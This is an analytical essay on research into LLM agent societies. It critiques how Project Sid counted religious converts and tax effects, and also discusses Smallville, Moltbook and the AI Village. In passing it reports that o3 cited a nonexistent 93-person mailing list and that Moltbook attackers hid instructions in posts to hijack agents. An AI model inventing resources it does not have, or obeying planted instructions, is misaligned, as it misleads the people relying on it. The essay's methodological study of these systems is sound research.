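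The agents became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most kept the same role over time. Their actions largely matched their roles. For example, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, and guards crafted fences. Scouts and strategists appeared in a village with a military goal, and curators and collectors appeared in one with an artistic goal.

Without the social-awareness module, agents couldn't form profiles of each other, and the division of labour broke down. Roles became more alike across the village and didn't last. Ahn and colleagues measured the variety of roles by entropy, for which the standard formula is:

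H = −Σ p log₂ p

p is the share of agents in each role. If all 30 agents are farmers, the entropy H is 0. If they split evenly among six roles, H is about 2.58. Entropy was lower without the module. The results come from three simulations of each kind of village.

This could be enlistment, such as a farmer asking a neighbour to fetch iron. It could also be parallel adjustment, in which each agent sees what the others are doing and picks a useful task that is still undone, without being asked.

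The design favours agents adjusting to one another in parallel. Each agent's prompt already includes what everyone else is doing, so nobody has to make a request. The personality they share is independent, prefers "to work solo", and lets others know what it is doing. Such an agent will announce that it is farming and let the others decide how to respond.

The ablation doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because removing the module takes away an agent's picture of its neighbours, which it would need both to respond to requests and to adjust on its own. A more useful test would keep the summaries and stop the agents from talking. If they still became farmers and guards, requests would be unnecessary. The chat logs could also be used to count how often an agent changed its aim just after another asked it to. Ahn and colleagues report neither the test nor the count, so their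 result is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they enlist one another.

The prompt may also account for some of the stability, because it instructs the model to keep an agent's aim unless the agent has none or has already accomplished it. That can't be the whole explanation if the agents without the module had the same instruction, since their roles kept changing.

### Events that may never have happened

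The themes that Ahn and colleagues found in the 500-agent run include dance parties, talent shows, meditation circles, town halls and pasta-themed gatherings. These themes could suggest dozens of events like Isabella's party, since each would need an organiser, some helpers and a crowd.

The list, however, comes from summaries of the agents' goals, not a record of what they did. The paper reports no dates, guest lists or attendance for any of these events. One of the 13 themes is an error rather than an activity. "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome" is the summary's name for agents focusing too much on particular resources.

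The agents may not have been able to organise much in any case. Ahn and colleagues report that the agents had trouble navigating and working together on tasks such as building.

The run's data could settle some of this. The researchers recorded where agents were and what they said, so they could look for a group that gathered at one place soon after someone announced a dance there. A crowd alone wouldn't be enough evidence, since 33 agents started close together in each town. Some agents would also need to have come from further away, or to have stopped what they were doing to help set up.

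## Winning agents over: religious converts and tax votes in Project Sid

Conversion is a lasting change in what an agent believes or supports, whereas Maria could help Isabella decorate the cafe and return to her own affairs the next day. A convert can also win over others without the original preacher.

Sociologists had to decide how to recognise religious conversion in people long before anyone simulated it. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small American religious group whose members expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. Declarations of belief are easy to fake, and the group's core members dismissed several professed believers as insincere. Lofland and Stark therefore separated verbal converts, whom the core members accepted as sincere but who took no active part, from total converts, who also gave time, energy or money. They called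 a total convert a "deployable agent", someone the group could send out to win others.

Project Sid has one experiment that measures what agents say and another that measures what they do. In the first, the researchers counted religious converts by the words they used. In the second, the researchers measured how much tax agents paid after a campaign and a vote.

### Twenty priests and four keywords

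The religious experiment was part of the two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents in *Project Sid*. The researchers placed 33 agents in each of six small towns and scattered the rest across the countryside between them. All 20 priests of the Flying Spaghetti Monster started in the town of Meadowbrook. If they were among its 33 residents, as seems likely, they outnumbered the 13 ordinary agents there. To spread much further, the religion had to reach travellers, agents in the countryside or residents of the next town, about 200 blocks away according to the coordinates in one priest's memory.

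Early in the run, the priests often used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" in conversation. Ahn and colleagues treated these words as a sign of conversion and counted any other agent that said them as a direct convert. They counted an agent that said only "Pasta" or "Spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct, but not back.

The numbers of direct and indirect converts rose steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. Once they had started using the two main keywords, some agents used them often. Ahn and colleagues plot the totals over time but don't state them in the text.

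Project Sid also measured territory, defined as the total area within which others could hear a convert, with any overlap counted once. This area grew as priests and converts travelled to other towns. But it can grow without any new converts, because two converts who walk far enough apart cover twice the area they covered when standing together. It also includes places where a convert could be heard, whether or not it talked about religion there.

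### Mockers, refusers and cooks

One way to test the keyword measure is to apply it to agents whose views are obvious. The remarks in this table are invented.

| Remark | Result under the keyword rule |
|---|---|
| "A Spaghetti Monster? That's the silliest god I've ever heard of." | Direct convert |
| "Thank you, but I don't want to become a Pastafarian." | Direct convert |
| "I'm cooking pasta for the miners tonight." | Indirect convert |
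| "I believe every word you said, and I'll preach it in Woodhaven." | Not a convert |

Counting refusals as conversions is probably the most serious of these errors, because a polite refusal often names the faith being offered. Priests who keep inviting people will hear many refusals, and each one that names the faith adds a convert to the count. Ahn and colleagues describe no step that separates agents who accepted the faith from agents who turned it down.

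The cook is less of a problem than she seems, because Minecraft has no pasta. An agent who talks about it may well have picked up the word from a priest or from someone who had met one. In their list of themes from the run, the researchers describe pasta-themed gatherings as often linked to the church. Talk of pasta is therefore decent evidence that the priests' vocabulary had reached an agent. Such an agent is comparable to a Smallville resident who has heard about Isabella's party, which isn't enough to count as a guest.

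The choice of religion makes it harder to judge whether the agents' belief is sincere. The same list calls the church a "parody religion used humorously to build community", and the agents' language model had presumably learned this from its training data. An agent could play along with a priest like Norman, as a person might, and the model could add doctrine that no priest had mentioned. Ahn and colleagues wanted to track whether the faith became diluted as well as how far it spread, but four keywords aren't enough to tell whether an agent's version still resembles Norman's.

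The count is a reasonable measure of how far a distinctive vocabulary spread. It supports the claim that 20 talkative agents in one town can get agents elsewhere to use their words, but it doesn't measure how many of those agents they won over.

### A count that cannot fall

This method is least able to detect whether a conversion lasts. An agent that says "Pastafarian" once in the first ten minutes and never again still counts as a direct convert at the end of the run. The number of indirect converts can fall only when some of them become direct converts, so the total never falls.

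A simple calculation shows how much of a rising curve the counting rule can produce by itself. Suppose each of the 480 ordinary agents has a 2 per cent chance of using a keyword in any ten minutes, for whatever reason, and nothing that anyone says ever changes this chance. After n periods of ten minutes, the expected count is:

converts = 480 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| Time into the run | Agents using a keyword in the last ten minutes | Converts counted so far |
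|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 10 | 28 |
| 1 hour | about 10 | 55 |
| 2 hours | about 10 | 103 |
| 2½ hours | about 10 | 125 |

In this example, the count rises steadily and has not levelled off after two hours, although interest in the religion stays flat. The real run must have differed somewhat, since some of its converts used the keywords frequently, while the agents in this example rarely repeat them. But the text doesn't give the number of frequent users or any indication of whether they kept using the keywords when no priest was nearby.

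Ahn and colleagues used a better method to map the spread of cultural themes in the same run. They marked each agent by whether it had mentioned a theme in the previous two minutes, and found that themes rose and fell in popularity within each town. Using the same window for Pastafarianism would have revealed agents that lost interest.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, used a measure that can move in both directions. They placed five agents with extreme views among 104 and instructed the five never to change their minds. Every agent rated matters such as its voting intention and its support for a candidate on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after up to five rounds of interaction. The researchers then calculated how far the average had moved towards the extremists:

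shift = average rating at the end − average rating at the start

They reversed the sign when the extremists' rating was 1 instead of 7. In a congressional election scenario, the average shift over three runs depended heavily on the language model.

| Model | Average shift towards the extremists | Agents ending near either end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 79% |
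| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 42% |

The five extremists account for little of the change in the average. Even if all five had moved across the whole scale, the average of 104 agents would have changed by only 5 × 6 / 104, or 0.29. The other agents must have moved as well, and those running on Claude moved much less. A preacher's success in one simulated town may therefore depend as much on the listeners' model as on the preaching.

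The cause of these shifts is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, and did not run the opinion scenarios without extremists. In a scenario about a financial crisis, the average shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. One extremist may have been enough because its message reached the whole network. But the agents might also have panicked about mortgage defaults and failing banks with no extremist present. This is less of a problem for Project Sid, since few agents would bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster unprompted.

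### What talk can show about belief

Snow and Machalek (1983) make a respectable case in *The Convert as a Social Type* for identifying converts by how they talk, based on a long study of an American Buddhist movement. They consider membership a poor guide because people join groups with very different degrees of commitment, and they are wary of public displays of awakening because groups often press newcomers to produce them. They looked instead at the form of a person's talk. Converts retold their past as a mistake, explained events by a single scheme, refused to compare their faith with others and took on the role of convert in everything they did.

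A researcher could search Project Sid's chat logs for these four habits, which would be much better than searching for keywords. The mocker, the refuser and the cook would all fail this test, and the agent who promised to preach in Woodhaven might pass.

A conversion story would still be weaker evidence of conversion in an agent than in a person. The seed of an ordinary villager like Nona gives her hardly any past to retell. A language model has also been trained on many conversion stories, so it can write a convincing one for a character even if her next action has nothing to do with religion, such as mining coal.

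Studies disagree about how closely what language models say matches what they do, partly because they compare different kinds of statements. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three fairly small models predict how people with various traits would behave in a game, and then play the game as those people. Each player decides how much of $10 to entrust to a stranger. The models correctly ranked the effect of openness, a personality trait, but when they predicted amounts in dollars, they misjudged the share of variation it explained by more than 50 percentage points. For education, the order they predicted ran counter to the order in their characters' behavior, however the researchers phrased the question.

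*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a much closer match between what agents said and did in poker. The agents mostly made the move they had announced, and the failures were between their reasoning and the announcement. The two results are compatible, because a statement about the next action is good evidence of that action, while a general opinion about how a character behaves is not. An agent's mention of the Spaghetti Monster is usually neither kind of statement, and may just be small talk.

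Actions would be harder to fake than words. Norman and Nona each started with 16 diamonds, and an agent that gave some to the church, or left its work to preach in another town, would have shown more commitment than one that talked about pasta. In press coverage of the project's launch, it was the priest who gave something up. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* reports that a priest became the most active trader by bribing townsfolk to convert, and Future Commerce's *The Miner, The Merchant, and The Priest* (2024) also describes a priest who paid for disciples. Ahn and colleagues' technical report doesn't mention any bribes. If the story is accurate, it is good evidence of the priest's zeal, but the bribes gave the disciples a reason to profess belief whether or not they held it.

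### Converts who make converts

Lofland and Stark's group grew faster over time. It won five converts in its first two years in the United States, had about 20 by mid-1963 and more than 150 adherents by the end of 1964. Growth is likely to speed up if recruits go on to recruit others, as this group expected them to do in all their spare time.

The quantity to measure is the number of new converts that each convert makes. Suppose the priests win over 60 agents, those 60 win over 30 more, the 30 win over 15, and so on, so that each convert makes half a convert on average. The total approaches:

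60 + 30 + 15 + … = 60 / (1 − 0.5) = 120

Half of these converts heard the faith from another convert, so each convert recruited an average of 0.5 others. As with the news of a party in the cascade model, that average has to be above 1 for the spread to sustain itself, so growth would soon stop if the priests stopped preaching.

Dividing the converts made by other converts by all converts is a poor way to calculate this number. The result is always below 1, however fast the faith is spreading, because the priests must have made at least some of the converts. The total also includes the most recent converts, who have had no time to preach. A fairer estimate would take the agents that converted in the first half hour and count how many others each of them won over in the next hour.

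Ahn and colleagues collected the data for such a count. For each convert, they identified when it first heard a religious keyword, which they called a critical exposure, and drew a link from the speaker to the listener. Links from priests are primary recruitment, and links from converts are secondary. Ahn and colleagues published the network as a diagram but didn't state how many links are of each kind. They wrote that the religion spread as both priests and converts travelled, which suggests that some recruitment was secondary.

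Even a full count of these links could identify the wrong persuader, because an agent is not necessarily won over by whoever it first hears a word from. If an agent heard a neighbour joke about the Spaghetti Monster and then listened to Norman for an hour, the link would point to the neighbour. In Meadowbrook, where priests were everywhere, the link could instead point to a priest when a friend later persuaded the agent.

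Silencing the priests after the first hour would be a cleaner test. If new converts kept appearing at the same rate, earlier converts must have been recruiting them. The existing logs might contain a similar case, such as a town that converts reached before any priest did.

In Lofland and Stark's account, a verbal convert became a total one only through intensive interaction with other members. That was the last of seven conditions, the first being a felt tension in the person's life. Lofland later said that the model was not meant for wider application, as Breschel notes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, which is a reason not to expect the same sequence in Minecraft. Whether an agent goes from listening to preaching depends partly on how it was engineered. Altera reports that agents too intent on their own goals failed at joint tasks, so its developers had them keep those goals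 while paying attention to social influence. With a different balance, the same sermon might lead none of the miners to become missionaries, or half of them.

### A campaign, a vote and ten tax seasons

The tax experiment measured how much of their belongings agents gave up. Every 120 seconds, the 25 voters received a signal to put a share into a community chest, and they had 20 seconds to do so. At the starting rate of 20 per cent, an agent that gathered nothing new would have about a third of its belongings left after five contributions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 9 per cent, it would have 62 per cent left.

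Ahn and colleagues left out police because agents that enforce the law would have been complicated to build, although in several runs a guard stood by the chests on his own initiative. The other agents were the three campaigners and an election manager in a remote location.

| Time (seconds) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 600 | Five tax seasons under the original 20% rule |
| 300 | Voters and campaigners commented on the constitution |
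| 360 | The election manager turned the comments into amendments |
| 420 | The 25 voters voted |
| 480 | The manager had counted the votes and put the amendments into effect |
| 600 | All agents received the new constitution |
| 600 to 1,200 | Five more tax seasons |

Ahn and colleagues ran the tax vote experiment with the full agents, with a constitution that stayed the same whatever the agents said, and with reduced agents that lacked the social and goal modules, among other modules. They ran each version four times with campaigners for one side and four times with campaigners for the other, for a total of 24 runs.

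| Version | Payments with pro-tax campaigners | Payments with anti-tax campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution open to change | Rose | Fell |
| Full agents, constitution frozen | Stayed constant | Stayed constant |
| Reduced agents, constitution open to change | Rose | Rose |

In the anti-tax run that Project Sid presents as an example, average payments fell from 20 per cent to 9. Payments are a much better measure than keywords because they can go up or down and they cost the agent something. A keyword count can also include an agent that uses the keyword while refusing to convert, whereas a refusal to pay isn't counted as a payment.

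### From a conversation to the chest

A campaigner's words must pass through several calls to a language model before they can affect anyone's tax payments. A campaigner, such as the warrior Thorin, talks to a voter, who later comments on the constitution. The prompt for that comment contains the voter's recent notes and instructions to draw on its experiences, motives and conversations with others. It also includes questions about what should change and what the voter thinks limits it. These questions invite complaints more than contentment, and for a builder like Axel, whose seed doesn't mention taxes, a talk with Thorin may be most of what the notes contain about them.

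The election manager then reads all the comments and writes a few amendments. Voters answer yes, no or abstain on each amendment, without giving reasons. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, picks out the amendments that passed, and GPT-4o rewrites the constitution to match. When the next tax season starts, the agents decide how much to put in the chest.

Ahn and colleagues report that the campaigners heavily influenced both the comments and the votes, but give no vote counts in the text. The campaigners could also shape the new law directly, because they wrote 3 of the 28 comments that reached the election manager. The manager had instructions to produce amendments that "reflect all thought processes and opinions", so a rate that only Thorin had proposed could go on the ballot. This may be how the 5 to 10 per cent in his seed became law in the example run.

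Campaigners had no vote, so the voters still had to approve the proposed amendment. The wording of the prompt, which instructed each voter to "look at all amendment proposals presented to you and vote for them", may have helped. A cooperative model could take this as a request to approve everything on the list. If so, the drafting would matter more than the vote, because a campaign could succeed by getting its proposal onto the ballot.

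Two further versions of the experiment would separate these routes, one in which the campaigners talk to voters but send no comments to the manager, and another in which they send comments but talk to nobody. If payments fell as far in the second version as in the original, Thorin's conversations would have made little difference.

Other simulated elections depend less on persuasion and more on self-interest or loyalty to a leader. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents elect a tax planner every year. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, which left the third about 25 per cent worse off. Both gained from the arrangement, so neither needed persuading. CryptoSlate also describes an earlier Project Sid demonstration with two simulated governments. The one modelled on Donald Trump passed laws for more police, and the one modelled on Kamala Harris removed the death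 penalty. A language model has already learned a good deal about both politicians in training, so the new laws could reflect that knowledge as easily as any campaigning. The article doesn't report whether the agents behaved differently under the new laws.

### Voters who complained and paid

Ten minutes of campaigning did not change how much tax voters paid. Average payments stayed at roughly the legal 20 per cent until the middle of each run, whether the campaigners praised or attacked taxes. Payments changed after the new constitution was introduced. In runs where the constitution was frozen, they did not change, even though the campaigners had the full 20 minutes to make their case.

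So the campaigners changed how much agents paid only by changing the tax law. They could persuade a voter to call the tax too high and vote to cut it, but not to pay less while the law required 20 per cent. By Lofland and Stark's standard, a voter persuaded by Thorin looks at first like a verbal convert. Its vote was a deed of sorts, but it required no sacrifice, and the voter kept paying the tax it had voted against.

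The agents may have been respecting the law, as people do when they pay taxes they want to abolish. A simpler explanation is that they followed the text of the constitution, since a constitutional requirement to pay 20 per cent is close to an instruction and language models are trained to follow instructions. The frozen runs can't separate these explanations. Voluntary contributions would be more informative, because no text would specify an amount and any difference between the two campaigns would have to come from what the agents had said to each other.

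Ahn and colleagues conclude that the modules missing from the reduced agents are necessary for influence to spread among the voters. This is consistent with the result that opposite campaigns no longer had opposite effects. But several modules were removed at once, so the experiment can't show whether the campaigners argued badly, the voters failed to take in the arguments, or the voters' comments left the arguments out.

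It is also odd that payments rose under both campaigns. Perhaps GPT-4o's suggestions for improving a constitution tend to favour better-funded communities. If so, payments among the full agents might have risen a little without any campaigners, and the pro-tax side would deserve less credit for its success than the anti-tax side. Because no run left the campaigners out, the gap in payments between the two campaigns is a safer measure of their influence than the change from the original 20 per cent.

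The experiment doesn't show how long the voters' opinions lasted either. Low payments in the second half of a run could mean that voters still agreed with Thorin, or just that the law now set a lower rate. To find out, the researchers could have removed the campaigners, held a second vote on restoring the old rate and counted how many voters argued against it with their neighbours. That count would also have tested secondary recruitment.

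Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows that agents can change their conduct without a new law. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. This time the researchers ran the game both with and without extremists, which were agents instructed to keep defecting. Among agents running on GPT-5.5, 95.4 per cent of choices were cooperative without extremists, compared with 83.0 per cent with them.

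If there were five such agents, the study's usual number, their own choices would have lowered the figure only to about 91 per cent. The other eight points or so would have come from ordinary agents cooperating less. But an agent that defects after a neighbour has cheated it may only be protecting itself. A researcher would want to see it defect against a neighbour who had always cooperated before counting it as a convert.

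## What a sandbox can establish that reports from the open internet cannot

Chen and colleagues could estimate how much the extremists lowered cooperation because they had also run the game without the extremists. On the open internet, researchers can rarely replay events with one thing removed.

Researchers who study recruitment in a sandbox know the seed, which helps them identify who started it, and the population, which helps them work out what share of the agents it reached. They can keep complete logs to trace who told whom. They can also restart from the same point to test whether the outcome was chance, and change one component or condition at a time to test what caused it. Two well-known cases from the open internet show how hard these questions are to answer without that control.

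Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People run their own agents with an open-source program called OpenClaw, and the agents post, comment and vote. Within days, some agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with tenets and a theology of moulting.

The other is the AI Village, in which the organisation AI Digest gives models from several companies a shared chat and access to the real internet. In May 2025 its staff gave four agents the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. About 25 people came to the celebration in a San Francisco park the following month.

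### Who started it

In Smallville, only Isabella knew about the party at the start, because the researchers had put it in her memory and nobody else's. A Moltbook agent's owner writes the equivalent text in configuration files such as SOUL.md. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), these files stay on the owner's private machine and outsiders cannot read them from the platform. Outsiders who see a Moltbook agent preaching therefore cannot tell from the platform whether it was instructed to win converts or took up religion unprompted.

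The preacher could also be a person. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how humans could post as agents by sending the site a simple web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the platform had "no mechanism to verify" that an agent was AI.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the time between an agent's posts:

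CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral phenomena, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough. Suppose an agent wakes on schedule without human intervention and posts each time with probability p. Its CoV is then √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. Skipped posts alone can't raise the CoV above 1, but an interruption can. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the period Li studied. If 19 of an agent's intervals last four hours and one lasts 48, its CoV is above 1.5.

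The method also can't detect standing instructions. If an owner writes "found a religion" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone, the agent will preach on schedule and look autonomous under this test, as Norman would.

AI Digest is much more open about how it seeded the AI Village. It publishes the message in which a staff member gave the agents their goal. In the terms used for Smallville, recruiting would serve this goal, since the agents could hardly celebrate with 100 people without inviting any. The staff also stepped in later, when the agents got stuck searching for a venue. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that by day 20 the staff asked them to drop the search and pick a park. One agent, OpenAI's o3, immediately chose Dolores Park. This human steering is on record, but it means the agents didn't organise the event entirely by themselves.

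### What share it reached

Half of Isabella's 24 possible guests knew about her party. For Moltbook, the total number of agents is uncertain. Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, and anyone could register millions more with a short program. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) covers 27,269 agents and reports 51 subscribers to the Crustafarian forum.

| Total used | Number | Share subscribed |
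|---|---|---|
| Human owners | 17,000 | 0.3% |
| Agents in the study | 27,269 | 0.19% |
| Registered agents | 1,500,000 | 0.003% |

The highest share is 88 times the lowest, and none of the totals is clearly right. One owner may run several working agents, and many registered agents may never have done anything. Counting messages doesn't help much either, because Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments.

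The number of agents in the AI Village is known, but the number of people they reached is not. Twenty-five guests would be a very good result if 50 people had seen the invitation, but a poor one if 50,000 had.

### Who told whom

Smallville's log contains every conversation, including those with agents that heard about the party and did nothing. Moltbook's public record contains posts and comments, but not what each agent read. An agent that read a Crustafarian sermon and ignored it leaves no public trace, so the record is biased towards successful recruitment. Even an agent's owner may not know what it read, because its memory files usually don't hold its full browsing history.

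One step in the AI Village's recruitment is well documented because the recruit wrote about it. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes seeing a tweet about the event the day before and offering to facilitate. Fifteen minutes later Claude 3.7, one of the agents, replied by email with the time, place and duties, which included reading the story aloud. But no log can list the people who saw the same tweet and did not attend.

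Researchers can also use logs to catch agents' false claims. During the preparations, o3 referred to a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, all four agents then spent four days trying to recover it. An outsider who saw only a message about the list might have thought the agents had 93 contacts to invite.

### Whether it was chance

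A researcher can save a sandbox at a chosen moment and run it forward several times. Choi and colleagues, for example, continued the same 13 February with and without the article about swine flu.

However, the same start doesn't produce the same run. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, fixed the random numbers in their simulated town, but the language model ran on a company's servers and could still answer the same prompt differently. This variation is useful because several runs from one start show how much of an outcome is luck.

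Moltbook opened only once, and researchers cannot rerun it as they can a sandbox. *Agents in the Wild* counts 50 forums related to religion there, of which Crustafarianism became the best known. Judging how persuasive agents are by Crustafarianism alone ignores 49 less successful cases, and even the full count omits any religion that never got a forum.

Sandbox researchers can make the same mistake if they run a town several times and write up only the liveliest run. The software can record every failure, but readers learn about failures only if researchers report them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues published all 79 main runs and 16 pilot runs.

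### What caused it

In a sandbox, researchers can test a cause by replacing it, as Altera's team did with the tax campaigners and Choi and colleagues did with the article about swine flu.

On the open internet, researchers mostly have to wait for a natural experiment. Moltbook had one when the shutdown reset every agent's login and each owner had to reconnect by hand. Li found that agents with irregular timing returned first, which fits the idea that people were operating them closely. But a quick return shows only that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the agent's posts.

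Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, conclude that it is hard to tell from Moltbook's public traces how much of the agents' behavior came from their own decisions and how much from their users. They call for test environments where researchers can isolate causes.

The AI Village's staff suspect that the search for a venue would have gone better if one of Anthropic's Claude models had led it instead of o3, but they haven't tested this. In a sandbox, they could restart the search with Claude in charge and compare the results.

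### What the open internet offers instead

Schiavo is in one respect a better example of a recruit than anyone in Smallville, because nobody wrote Schiavo's character. In Smallville, the team that wrote Isabella's party into her memory also wrote the character of every possible guest. Schiavo knew only vaguely about AI Digest's experiments, presumably had other things to do that evening, and volunteered for personal reasons, including an interest in the psychology of AI models. The case is also more complete than Maria's help with the decorations, since it includes an offer, instructions and a finished job.

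That reason for volunteering makes the result harder to generalise. Some people may have come because AI agents had organised the event, and they might not come to a tenth one. Still, the AI Village's single case is enough to show that agents, with some help from staff, can bring real strangers to a real park. Smallville could not have shown this, however many times it was run.

Moltbook is larger than the sandboxes and has real stakes. Li points to cryptocurrency speculation there and to attackers who hide instructions in posts to hijack other agents. A designer building a friendly town would probably leave out both. Lee and colleagues also object to Smallville as a model of a society because its residents share cooperative goals and are too few for complex group behaviour. An agent recruiting on Moltbook may meet rivals, swindlers and agents with different instructions.

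Open settings are therefore good for discovering kinds of recruitment that nobody thought of, and sandboxes are good for finding out how those kinds work. The AI Village is partly controlled, with a published goal and a known set of agents. It mainly lacks a repeat run under the same conditions and a count of the people who saw the invitation.

### How far the sandbox studies used their control

A sandbox makes all five advantages available, but researchers still have to use them and publish the results.

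| Experiment | Seed published | Population known | Messages traced | Runs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville, party | Isabella's in paraphrase; code released | 25 | Yes, with a diagram of the invitation's path | 1 | None for the spread |
| Project Sid, religion | Two examples out of 500 | 500 | First exposure to a keyword, as a diagram | 1 | None |
| Project Sid, taxes | Examples of campaigners and a voter | 29 | Not from campaigner to voter | 24, four of each kind | Opposite campaigns, frozen law, reduced agents |
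| Smallville, swine flu | Relationship map, prompts and articles | 25 | Count of aware agents, but no path | 3 pairs and 1 extra | No article, diabetes article |

In every study, the researchers knew which agents made up the population. None of the studies had both a published record of the message's path and repeated runs with a comparison. Two experiments traced the path but were each run only once, and the two with repeated runs and comparisons had no published path. So the claims about how recruitment spreads from agent to agent rest on single runs, while the better-tested claims are about what agents did after an article or a change in the law.

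*Project Sid* doesn't report repeating its religion simulation without priests, or with the same 20 priests spread over six towns, so it can't show how much the growth in converts depended on the number of priests or on their starting together in Meadowbrook.

### What the Smallville ablation tested

Park and colleagues carefully compared how believable agents' interview answers were, but they did not compare recruitment this way. They wrote 25 interview questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Agents answered with their full architecture and with parts of their memory switched off. Human crowdworkers also wrote answers in character after watching a replay of the agent's life. One hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability, and the team converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players.

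| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows.

The ratings don't show that invitations need any of these kinds of memory, because every agent had already run with the full architecture for both days. An agent that answered without access to its plans had still used those plans when it went to the party or stayed away.

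Park and colleagues did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would diverge. That reason is sensible for interview answers, because evaluators could compare several answers from one agent about the same life, without differences between lives getting in the way. The team adds that the design probably understates the effect, since an agent without memory would also have lived its two days differently.

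In a study of how an invitation spreads, the divergence between versions of the town is the result. For example, only four agents might hear about the party in a town without reflections, compared with 13 in the full town. Researchers would need several runs of each version to tell such an effect from luck. Cost may have mattered too, because a single run took days and thousands of dollars, and five runs of each of the four versions would have meant 20 runs.

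### What three or four runs can show

The table gives the lowest true success rate at which a party would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in every run.

| Runs, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

One successful party shows that success is possible, but the party might still fail in most runs of the same simulation. Even after four successes, it might fail in half of all runs.

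Averages have the same problem. In the swine flu experiment, the three pairs of runs differed by 0, 4 and 2 in the number of agents who knew about the party, and by 7, 4 and 7 in the number who were in the cafe. The usual 95 per cent interval for the average difference is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of pairs, and t is a multiplier that is large for small samples. For three pairs, t is 4.30.

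| Drop after the flu article | Mean | s | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who knew about the party | 2 | 2.00 | −3.0 to 7.0 |
| Agents in the cafe | 6 | 1.73 | 1.7 to 10.3 |

The fall in attendance is large enough to detect with three pairs, although its true size could be anywhere from about two agents to ten. The fall in awareness could easily be due to chance. With twelve pairs and the same scatter, the interval for awareness would narrow to between 0.7 and 3.3, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the article reduced awareness. The formula also assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which three pairs are too few to check.

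Four runs on each side are somewhat better. If campaigners had no effect, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that payments in all four runs with pro-tax campaigners would end above those in all four with anti-tax campaigners. That result would be decent evidence about which way campaigners move taxes but would leave the size of the effect uncertain.

Real runs can vary even more than these. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a town of ten agents on xAI's Grok model three times under identical rules, and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. In another study, they compared two ways of proving reported crimes, with five runs of each. The totals were almost equal, at 260 and 267 crimes, but one matched pair of runs had 123 crimes under the first method and 21 under the second, while another had 2 and 65. A team that ran only one of these pairs could have reported a large effect, whose direction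 would have depended on the pair. Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat three to five runs as enough only for description, and did no significance tests.

### One invitation with all five advantages

An experiment on Isabella's party could use all five advantages. The researchers would publish all 25 starting descriptions and check that only Isabella's mentioned the party and that hers contained no instruction to invite people. They would save the town's state on the morning of 13 February and run it forward from there 20 times in each of four versions.

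| Version | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | How far the news spreads and how many guests come |
| No relay | The software removes the party from everyone's remarks except Isabella's | How many agents hear only because others pass the news on |
| No party | Isabella has no plan to hold one | How many agents would be in the cafe anyway |
| Firm plan | The software puts every accepted invitation into the guest's plan for the 14th | How many willing guests the planning step loses |

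The firm-plan version should branch from the original runs on the night of the 13th. Both versions would then begin the day of the party with the same agents knowing about it, so any difference in attendance would come from what happened afterwards.

For every agent in every run, the researchers would record when it first heard about the party, who told it, whether it had the right time and place, whether its morning plan included the party, and where it was at 5 p.m. They would choose these measures before the first run and publish all 80 runs, including any in which Isabella told nobody.

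Twenty runs per version should be enough to detect a fairly small effect. If the number of aware agents varied between runs as much as it did after the flu article (a standard deviation of about 2.5), the researchers could measure the difference between two versions to within about 1.6 agents. At the 2023 price, 80 runs would have cost well over $100,000, but cheaper agents like those Yu and colleagues built would reduce the cost.

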